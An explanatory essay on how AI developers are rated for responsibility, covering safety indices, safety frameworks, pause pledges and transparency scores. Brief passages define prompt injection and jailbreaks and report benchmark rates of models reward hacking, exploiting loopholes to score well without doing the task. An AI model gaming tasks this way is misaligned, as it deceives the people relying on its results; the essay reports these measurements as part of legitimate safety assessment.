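# How to rate AI developers as responsible or irresponsible

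## What does it mean to call an AI developer responsible, and who is asking?

AI developers are the companies that train AI models. Since 2023, several university groups, non-profits and commercial testing firms have graded the largest developers on safety. One of the broadest assessments is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as testing whether models can help with biological weapons and protecting employees who report problems. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Three companies failed: xAI, the French firm Mistral and the Chinese firm DeepSeek.

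The institute says its index assesses how responsibly these companies develop and deploy AI. "Responsible" can describe a company's intentions, the care it takes, its record or its effect on the world, and a company can do well on one of these and badly on another. Which matters most depends on who is asking.

### Who needs the judgement

An engineer choosing between job offers from two laboratories needs to know, among other things, how each one treats staff who object. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Its reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars the people who sign it from criticising the firm.

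A business that wants to run an AI model on its own servers has less use for that information. According to Zico Kolter, co-founder of the testing firm Gray Swan and a board member of OpenAI's foundation, quoted in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, such a customer wants to know that the model has "reasonable alignment built in", meaning that by default it behaves as its makers and users intend. Investors worry about what could cost the developer money. The Future of Life Institute's evidence includes two such events: a jury found against Meta for $375 million over children's safety, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release. Either kind of event can hurt shareholders who have no view on AI risk.

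Governments want to know what a model can do before its general release. *AISN #77*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, reports that OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the request of the US government, to allow time for assessments of its capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A researcher whom a company invites to test an unreleased model must instead decide whether to lend the company her time and her name, so she needs to know who pays and whether she may publish a bad result. The Future of Life Institute had doubts about current practice on both points, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their outside testers, and other companies disclose little about testers' freedom to publish.

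### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. The cutoff is partly a matter of choice. California's SB 53 sets it at more than 10^26 computing operations in training, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Future of Life Institute chose companies for its index by looking at a public leaderboard of models and at continued investment, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek in the index although the company had no model in the leaderboard's top ten on the day of selection.

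Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or do it more cheaply, such as a new way of training a model to write longer programs. Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, whether by accident, by misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. One example is a method for detecting that a model is deceiving its testers. Some research does both, and much of the disagreement over how to rate these companies starts with that overlap.

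A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. When Meta tested its Muse Spark model, for example, it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially help someone to produce or release a chemical or biological agent. Under Meta's framework, that result put the model at the "high risk" level. Meta then added safeguards, judged that they reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", and released the model.

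Outsiders know about this sequence because Meta published it in a system card, the report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards that a developer issues with the model (many companies say "model card"). The cards vary greatly in content. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 describes a test of laboratory troubleshooting built on 52 expert-written protocols and gives the scores of 12 scientists with doctorates for comparison. For DeepSeek's V4, the institute's researchers found no mention of biological or cyber risk tests.

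Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not the public can use it. It matters because a model can do damage before its release, and outside testing may come too late to cover that period. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its internal deployment related to outside testing, and it acknowledged that outside testing ended only after "some period of broad internal use".

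An open-weights model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai release such models. The alternative is to keep the model on the developer's own computers and let customers send requests to it. In 2023 the British government described the trade-off in a passage that Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues quote in their review of company safety policies for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge. Openness lets more people examine a low-risk model, but a developer that gives away the parameters mostly loses the ability to monitor how people use the model and to change or withdraw it after release.

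### Models and the companies that make them

Some ratings grade an AI product, while others grade the company that makes it. In *Toward a safer future* (2026), the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduces an index that grades models, for people choosing one. The index measures how reliably each model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether the refusals hold up against common tricks.

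A verdict on one model is a poor guide to its developer. Gray Swan's tracker covers 17 tests of how models behave, and iAfrica reports some of the results. On prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model is processing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. On reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%, against 0.8% for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The two Google figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different models and different tests, but someone who had seen only one of them would have the wrong idea of Google.

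Inferring how a model will perform from its developer's grade is no safer. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* advises buyers to treat the Future of Life Institute's grades as a check on a vendor's governance, because they do not certify how any single model performs in use. The grades can also go out of date. The institute's researchers looked at Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, and by December Gray Swan was testing several newer models from the same two companies. A company's grade is more useful if it describes practices that carry over from one model to the next, such as allowing outsiders to test models before release. The institute's grades do not fully separate such practices from the performance of particular models, because four of its nine indicators for current harms are benchmark scores of each company's leading model.

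### Four standards of responsibility

A hypothetical company, Tarn, helps separate the meanings of "responsible". Its founders left a larger laboratory because they thought it careless. Tarn's charter puts safety before profit and promises outside testing of every model. In its third year, the company trains a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Because a rival is about to launch, Tarn's managers test an early version for two weeks, skip the outside testing, let every engineer use the final version from the first day, and release it. A year later, nobody has traced any serious harm to the model, but two competitors have seen how well it sells, and each has cut testing to bring its next release forward by six months.

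Tarn is a responsible developer if judged by its stated aims, and its founders may well be sincere. It is not responsible if judged by the care it took, because the managers tested a version they did not release and broke their promise about outsiders. It has no record of causing harm. Its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened with Tarn in the field and what would have happened without it, looks bad if the two competitors would otherwise have kept to their schedules. But Tarn may have changed very little if a fourth company was a month away from releasing a similar model with no testing, and nobody outside that company can be sure whether it was.

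Stated aims are the easiest of these to observe and to produce. The Future of Life Institute's panel concluded that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation, which made stated commitments an unreliable proxy for safety practice. The panel still thought commitments were useful, because outsiders can hold a company to them.

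Most company ratings try to measure care. In its risk assessment domain, for example, the institute counts only tests that companies have carried out, not promises to test. This standard is attractive because raters judge a decision by what the company did at the time, so later luck, good or bad, does not change the verdict. Its weakness is that outsiders cannot see much of the care that companies take or fail to take. One serious omission is that the institute could not assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it.

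A record of harm is the most solid evidence for common harms, but much weaker evidence for rare disasters. Lawsuits over suicides and reports of sexual images of children counted heavily against several companies in the 2026 index. But suppose that ten companies each take a gamble once a year that has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance that all of them avoid catastrophe in a given year is 0.99^10, or about 90%. The chance that they all avoid it for five years is still about 60%, and in that case all ten would have clean records. Philosophers use the term moral luck for cases in which two people take the same risk and we blame the one whose risk turns out badly. The number of users also distorts the record, since a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will feature in more lawsuits than one with few, even if it is safer.

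Counterfactual effect is the standard most relevant to a job-seeker or volunteer researcher, because she is deciding whether to add her own effort to the company. It is also the standard with the least evidence. None of the institute's 37 indicators measures it, and people who have thought hard about it disagree about the effect real companies have.

### Negligence and recklessness

Critics often call AI companies reckless. In law that is a more serious charge than carelessness, and it needs a different kind of proof.

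Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same position. Courts compare the defendant's conduct with that standard, and the defendant's state of mind matters little. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is at fault if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would have prevented, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that outside testing would have cost Tarn $2 million and removed a 1% chance of the model's helping criminals do $1 billion of damage. Then P × L is $10 million, five times the cost of the tests, so skipping them was careless. Tarn would still not be liable for negligence unless someone was injured. Nobody can reliably estimate P for new kinds of AI harm, which is one reason raters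 work from lists of good practices.

Recklessness also involves a state of mind. Under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a person is reckless who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", whereas a negligent person should have noticed the risk but did not. The institute's restatement of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, also covers someone who knows facts that would make the danger obvious to others in the same position, which makes its definition slightly broader. Both definitions depend on what the defendant knew. If Tarn's early tests had shown the model breaking into a replica of a bank's network, and a manager had read the result and ordered the release anyway, "reckless" would be accurate. If nobody ran such a test, "negligent" is the better word.

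That gives companies a reason not to look for dangers, since a company is harder to convict of ignoring a danger it never looked for. Courts partly address this with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. It can also be unclear what a company knows. An engineer may know half of the relevant facts and a vice-president the other half, and American courts disagree about whether to add the two together.

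A developer's own documents can show that it knew about a risk. In its card for Muse Spark, Meta wrote that it could not rule out the model contributing substantially to chemical or biological attacks. If Meta had then released the model without safeguards, its own report would have been the main evidence against it. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. This remains an allegation, but it is more serious than a claim that the safeguards were poor because it concerns what the company chose to do.

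Public scorecards can rarely settle such questions. The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot independently verify what companies tell it and that it struggles to distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. A reader may fairly conclude from DeepSeek's silence about biological tests that the company has shown no evidence of care. But only internal documents or a witness could establish whether anyone at DeepSeek knew of a danger and went ahead.

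### Absolute and relative grades

An absolute grade compares a company with a fixed standard, and a relative grade compares it with its competitors. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues did both in 2023. They started with a British government list of 42 good practices for frontier AI safety. A group of 15 researchers gave each of six companies two points for each practice its published policy met, one for each it might meet and none for each it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. Percentages were converted to letter grades on a fixed scale, from an A at 90% or more to an F below 50%. Anthropic's 82% earned a B, and Meta's 48% an F. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also presented the six scores side by side, hoping that the companies would compete to improve.

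The Future of Life Institute tells its panel to grade companies against absolute standards, so a company's grade can change little even when its rank changes a lot. In 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while its grade went from a D to a D+. Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek had all received a D in the previous edition, and they were so close together that a third of a grade was enough to move Meta up two places. Likewise, Anthropic's first place shows only that the panel thought the other eight companies were worse, and a company could lead every ranking while running risks that most people would refuse to accept. The panel's opinion of Anthropic itself is reflected in its grade, a C+.

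Someone has to decide where to set an absolute standard, though, and that decision is open to challenge. All six companies in the 2023 review met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", and the reviewers suspected that its wording was too broad to test anything. Mistral, however, told the news agency AFP that the 2026 index's framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to an AFP story that NDTV ran as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The complaint has some merit, because a company that gives its models away cannot monitor users as a company with a closed model can. But a government worried about misuse may want a grade to reflect that risk.

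An absolute grade can be given to one company alone. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, grades only that company, against its legal duties and the agreement it signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. The site judges that OpenAI met the minimum for control by its non-profit foundation but missed the intent. On the foundation's board of 11, the number of members who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board rose from one to two. This grade would help a regulator decide whether OpenAI has kept its word, but not an engineer choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic, who needs a comparison.

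### The raters since 2023

The main ratings, in order of appearance or latest update, are these.

- October 2023: researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launch the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores ten companies on what they disclose and, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), deliberately does not rate their responsibility.
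- Autumn 2023: Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues score the safety policies of six companies.
- 2024: Zach Stein-Perlman, a co-author of that review, opens AI Lab Watch, a one-person site on what companies do to avert extreme risks, which he last updated in September 2025.
- Late 2024: the first AI Safety Index grades six companies. The Future of Life Institute lists it under November, while UNU, the United Nations University, dates the release to 11 December.
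- July and December 2025: the institute publishes its second and third editions.
- July 2026: the institute's fourth edition grades nine companies, and SaferAI, a research non-profit, updates its ratings of published safety frameworks.
- October 2026: the *OpenAI Report Card* marks a single company against its legal obligations.
- December 2026: Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan begin to publish safety results for individual models.

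The organizations that rate AI companies borrow from one another. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the underlying evidence, from SaferAI. It also builds on AI Lab Watch's record of which companies publish safety research. Its own panel does all the scoring, but when two of these ratings agree about a company, part of the reason may be that both used the same evidence.

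## What do published principles and safety pledges show?

AI developers have published promises about their own conduct for about a decade. The earliest were ethics principles, usually a page or two of values such as fairness, privacy, transparency and human control. Safety frameworks and pledges to governments came later. In all of these, a company states what it intends to do, which is evidence of its aims but only weak evidence of how careful it is. Some of these promises are far more binding than others, though, and outsiders can tell which ones.

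### Ethics principles

Ethics principles are so alike that they hardly help to tell one company from another. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute noted that at least 84 initiatives had published such principles. They had converged on something close to the four principles of medical ethics: respect people's choices, do good, avoid harm and act justly. Mittelstadt argued that these principles work in medicine because doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and have a legal duty to the patient. Doctors also have long-standing professional norms, tested ways to apply the principles to cases, and regulators who can take away their licences. AI developers have nothing comparable, and they answer to customers and shareholders as well as the public.

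Vague wording also makes published principles hard to compare. A company that promises fairness in a model for screening loan applicants might mean that the model approves the same share of men and women, or that it makes mistakes at the same rates for each. If men and women repay at different rates, no useful model can do both. Two companies with conflicting policies can therefore both promise fairness in good faith, and a rater who gives each a point for the promise hasn't learned which policy either one follows.

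### Military use

Outsiders can check whether a company has kept to a ban more easily than whether it has lived up to a value. When Google published its AI principles in 2018, it listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that breaks internationally accepted norms. Thousands of its employees had just protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google deleted the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Google still promises human oversight and respect for international law, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell if it broke that promise.

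Other companies also loosened their restrictions on military use. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, while still forbidding customers to develop weapons with its models, and Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies that November. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed earlier bans between 2024 and 2026, and that xAI and Mistral also seek defence partnerships. US officials allege that leading Chinese developers have military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny.

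The reversals show that a ban is a poor guide to what a company will do later if the company can delete it when a market opens. Whether military work is irresponsible is a separate question, and someone who thinks democracies need advanced AI for their defence may count the change in the companies' favour.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a harder case, because the company gave up business to keep its position. It accepted military customers but kept limits on domestic surveillance and on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Some rivals had signed broader agreements with the Pentagon, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. The company refused and lost the contract, and NDTV reports that the Pentagon then banned it. The refusal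 is much better evidence of sincerity than anything written in a charter, because a careless company would have had strong reason to give way.

It is weaker evidence of what the limits prevent. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) recounts a *Washington Post* report linking Anthropic's system to a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 children. The link still rests on press reporting. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about it, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He added that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision.

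If Anthropic reads its own limit this way, the limit is narrow, because the military may use a model to propose targets as long as a person approves them, however quickly. Amodei's answer also suggests the company cannot always tell whether a customer has stayed within the limit. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", and the institute advised the company to set stronger safeguards.

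### What companies commit to in their safety frameworks

A safety framework should be more informative than a set of principles, because it concerns particular dangers. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of developers promised to publish such frameworks, and some laws now require them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at SaferAI, rated the 12 companies that had published one. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), had promised to publish a framework but had not done so.

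SaferAI based its ratings on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed rare disasters for decades. It uses 65 criteria grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and how it will measure that risk. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A criterion scores 0% if the company's framework does not address it, 25% for partial and sparse treatment, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% only for an exemplary one. Within each dimension, more important criteria carry more weight.

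Under the risk modelling criterion, companies earn marks for working out how a dangerous ability would turn into actual harm. Meta scored highest, at 41%. It committed to developing threat scenarios for each catastrophe it worries about and to mapping the chain of causes, and it published examples. In one, an AI system breaks into a large company's network without human help, even though the network has every security update and requires more than a password to log in, and the attackers then demand a ransom. Meta lost marks because it did not estimate how likely or severe each scenario would be. No other company did either, and none committed to revising its scenarios based on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. xAI scored 31%, and the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%.

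A company also scores higher for writing "we will" than "we may consider", because outsiders know what to expect only when a commitment is firm. This helps explain why Meta scored a point higher than Google DeepMind, which relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other raters put Google DeepMind well above Meta.

The table gives the scores of the five rated companies that also appear in the Future of Life Institute's index. The median covers all 12 companies. The "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion.

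| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

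Cohere, a Canadian developer, had the lowest overall score, at 8%. Scores were low throughout partly because the criteria are what Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean that it is a third of the way to being safe. Companies would find it harder to justify falling short of 54%, because they could reach that score, triple the median, by copying practices that competitors had already put in writing. The gap is widest in governance, where the practices are familiar from other industries and need no scientific breakthrough. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero.

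No company reached 25% on risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to accept. Companies tended to write that they would avoid "severe" harm or keep risk "acceptable" without explaining how to tell when they had failed. A regulator could not tell from the framework alone whether such a company had broken its commitment.

The scores depend on judgement, so the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is not meaningful. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest. The table shows what companies were promising in 2025. Anthropic has since replaced the May 2025 policy that the researchers rated, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

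SaferAI rates companies' promises and does not check whether they keep them. Its first ratings, in 2024, also drew on research papers and system cards, but it dropped these because they may describe something a company did only once. As a result, a company can earn marks for a commitment and then ignore it. xAI committed in its framework to sharing the results of its safety tests, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A careful company with a thin framework would also score badly.

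### The White House commitments

The best evidence on whether AI companies keep general promises comes from their 2023 commitments to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting publicly on the models' limits, and protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft.

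*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, October 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the original text. The researchers searched the companies' own public disclosures through the end of 2024 for evidence. Two of them separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on about 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

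OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple was last with 13%. The average differs between versions of the paper. The version of record, in the conference proceedings, gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results, but the 16 scores it prints average 52.5%. The abstract on the publisher's page for Wang and colleagues' paper gives 52%. By any of these figures, the typical company could show evidence for only about half of what it had promised.

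The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none met all three indicators. Some of these zeros are weak evidence of carelessness, because a few signatories do not develop many models of their own, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. The companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting. The White House had not set up a way to check compliance privately either, so outsiders cannot tell good security from none.

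High scores can be just as misleading. The average score for watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-generated sound and images was 92%, largely because companies that don't make models for generating them passed automatically. Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, but companies also have a commercial reason to publish that information. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point because the commitment was too vague to justify withholding it.

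Companies could also meet the wording of their pledges without doing much. They had promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses in their systems. A year later, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch pointed out in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that the schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically complied but excluded jailbreaks. Jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards, are among the weaknesses most worth finding for an AI developer.

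It is also unclear how much of the good conduct the pledges caused. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both had at least 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. A company can keep a pledge without changing its conduct if it pledges only what it already does.

### Pause commitments

Keeping a pause commitment would be costly, since the company would have to stop building or selling its most advanced product. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, identifies a recurring commitment to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before suitable safeguards are ready. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

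Anthropic's change is the best documented. It used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures that kept the risks acceptable. The policy always had an exception, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor racing recklessly towards catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

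The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, commits the company to delaying development or release in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. In practice, this means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
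| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
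| A close competitor has such a model and weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row, which matters most, is an inference from what the policy leaves out. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

By April 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors did. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, ruled out releasing a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, or continuing to develop one whose risk remained above "high". In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote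 in May 2024 that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would put development or release on hold or take other protective steps. By February 2025, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did.

In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the "critical" level of risk if it could not reduce that risk. But a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could argue that its model did not qualify if a competitor's model already made the same attack possible.

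### Why companies tie their pledges to competitors

Anthropic's main reason is what it calls a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do together. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

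Anthropic's old policy gave its staff a reason to conclude that a model had not passed a danger threshold, because concluding that it had would force the company to pay for expensive safeguards or stop. Williams and Freund consider this a real problem. They add that if Anthropic had kept the pledge and relied on the exception, it would have been tempted to play down how much danger it was adding. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard and now has to publish regular reports on the overall risk of its models.

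But Williams and Freund think the change has drawbacks. A company that broke a promise to pause by releasing a dangerous model would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators. An actual pause would have shown governments that a leading developer was seriously frightened. A report in which the company admits to high risk and carries on is unlikely to have the same effect. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they may copy the weaker commitment without the new reports. Williams and Freund also argue that if only collective action will work, as Anthropic says, then Anthropic should be pressing much harder for regulation.

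The change also damaged trust. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had easily got the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the piece wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that some observers now consider all such commitments worthless. That goes too far, since some pledges are much easier to escape than others, but it is a natural reaction to learning about an exception only after the company needed it.

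Conditional pledges can fail to produce a pause even when everyone is sincere. If two developers each promise to pause if the other does, both keep their word whether they both pause or neither does, so the promises do nothing to bring about the safer outcome. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to know which of the situations it has set out applies. The same difficulty affects the companies' recent calls for a general slowdown. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that all of these proposals require several companies in several countries to stop at once on verifiable terms, and that nobody has offered to go first or settled who would judge.

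Conditional promises can work between rivals who distrust each other. Arms control treaties rely on them, but the stronger treaties provide for inspections so that each side can check whether the other has met the condition. AI developers have made conditional pledges without providing for such inspections.

### What makes a pledge informative

A pledge helps to identify responsible companies only if careless ones are less likely to make and keep it. Suppose that half of all developers are careful, and that 95% of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones publish ethics principles. A company with published principles then has a 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, chance of being careful, barely above the 50% for developers overall. Now suppose a pledge is so hard to keep that 60% of careful companies would keep it when tested, but only 10% of careless ones. A company that has kept it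 has a 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10), or about 86%, chance of being careful. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Anthropic's loss of a Pentagon contract deserves more weight than published value statements.

Even a pledge that would be hard to keep shows little if nobody can tell what the company promised. "We will not release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it for help with biological weapons, and we will publish the laboratory's report" is specific because a reader can describe in advance what would break it, which isn't possible with "We take biological risk seriously." It is also checkable, because anyone can see whether the report has been published. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that governments asking for commitments state precisely what the goal is and what evidence would show that a company has met it, fit the commitment to the company's business,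 and make it publicly verifiable.

Specific, checkable pledges are useful to outsiders even when companies break them, which may be one reason companies avoid making them. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its safety framework but left them out of the final version in August 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of its hacking ability.

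## How much should disclosure count?

Unlike a pledge, disclosure is about what a company has already done, or at least what it admits to. Most ratings rely heavily on disclosure because outsiders have little other evidence. It can be evidence of care, since a company cannot honestly report the results of a test it never ran. Publishing the details also lets critics look for mistakes, and a careless company has more reason to fear that scrutiny.

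But a developer can be open about its work without being careful. Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical company that tested an early version of its model and skipped the outside tests, had published a report admitting both. It would have been just as careless. Another company might test for three months, fix what it finds and publish nothing, because its lawyers expect any admitted flaw to turn up in a lawsuit. A rater who scored only disclosure would rank Tarn above this more careful company.

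Companies can also publish misleading evidence. Volkswagen's diesel cars and Merck's drug Vioxx both had published safety evidence. But *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on the cars, and that Merck obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years.

### How the transparency index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most detailed measure of what AI companies disclose. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other products are built. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. In the 2025 edition, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

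For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 companies to report on all 100 indicators for their flagship model, and seven agreed. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled reports from company websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. They also used an AI agent to search the same kinds of sources for information they had missed. Two researchers then independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion.

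Each company then had a week to make a first response, in which it could correct an error or disclose something new. Many companies had long email exchanges with the researchers. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points at this stage, and by 19 for AI21 Labs. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into dealing with the index.

Until 2024, a company earned the point for the "capabilities taxonomy" indicator by clearly describing several things its model could do, even if the description was incomplete. Wan and colleagues decided that descriptions as broad as "text generation" were useless, so in 2025 they asked for a list of the capabilities the company had optimised during post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model after its main training. A company that writes in its model card that the model is good at mathematics and coding now gets no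 point unless it makes clear that it trained the model for those skills on purpose. It can still earn the point by replying with a proper list. Seven of the 13 companies met this indicator.

The scorers do not judge whether the skills were sensible ones to train, so a company that listed "breaking into corporate networks" would earn the same point as one that listed "translating Portuguese". Companies can also earn some points by admitting that they don't know something. For example, a developer that rents its computers and does not know how much energy they used can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does know.

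### Why the average fell in 2025

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Who prepared the evidence | Average | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The original 100 | Researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The same 100 | Companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | Companies for 7, researchers for 6 | 40.69 | 95 |

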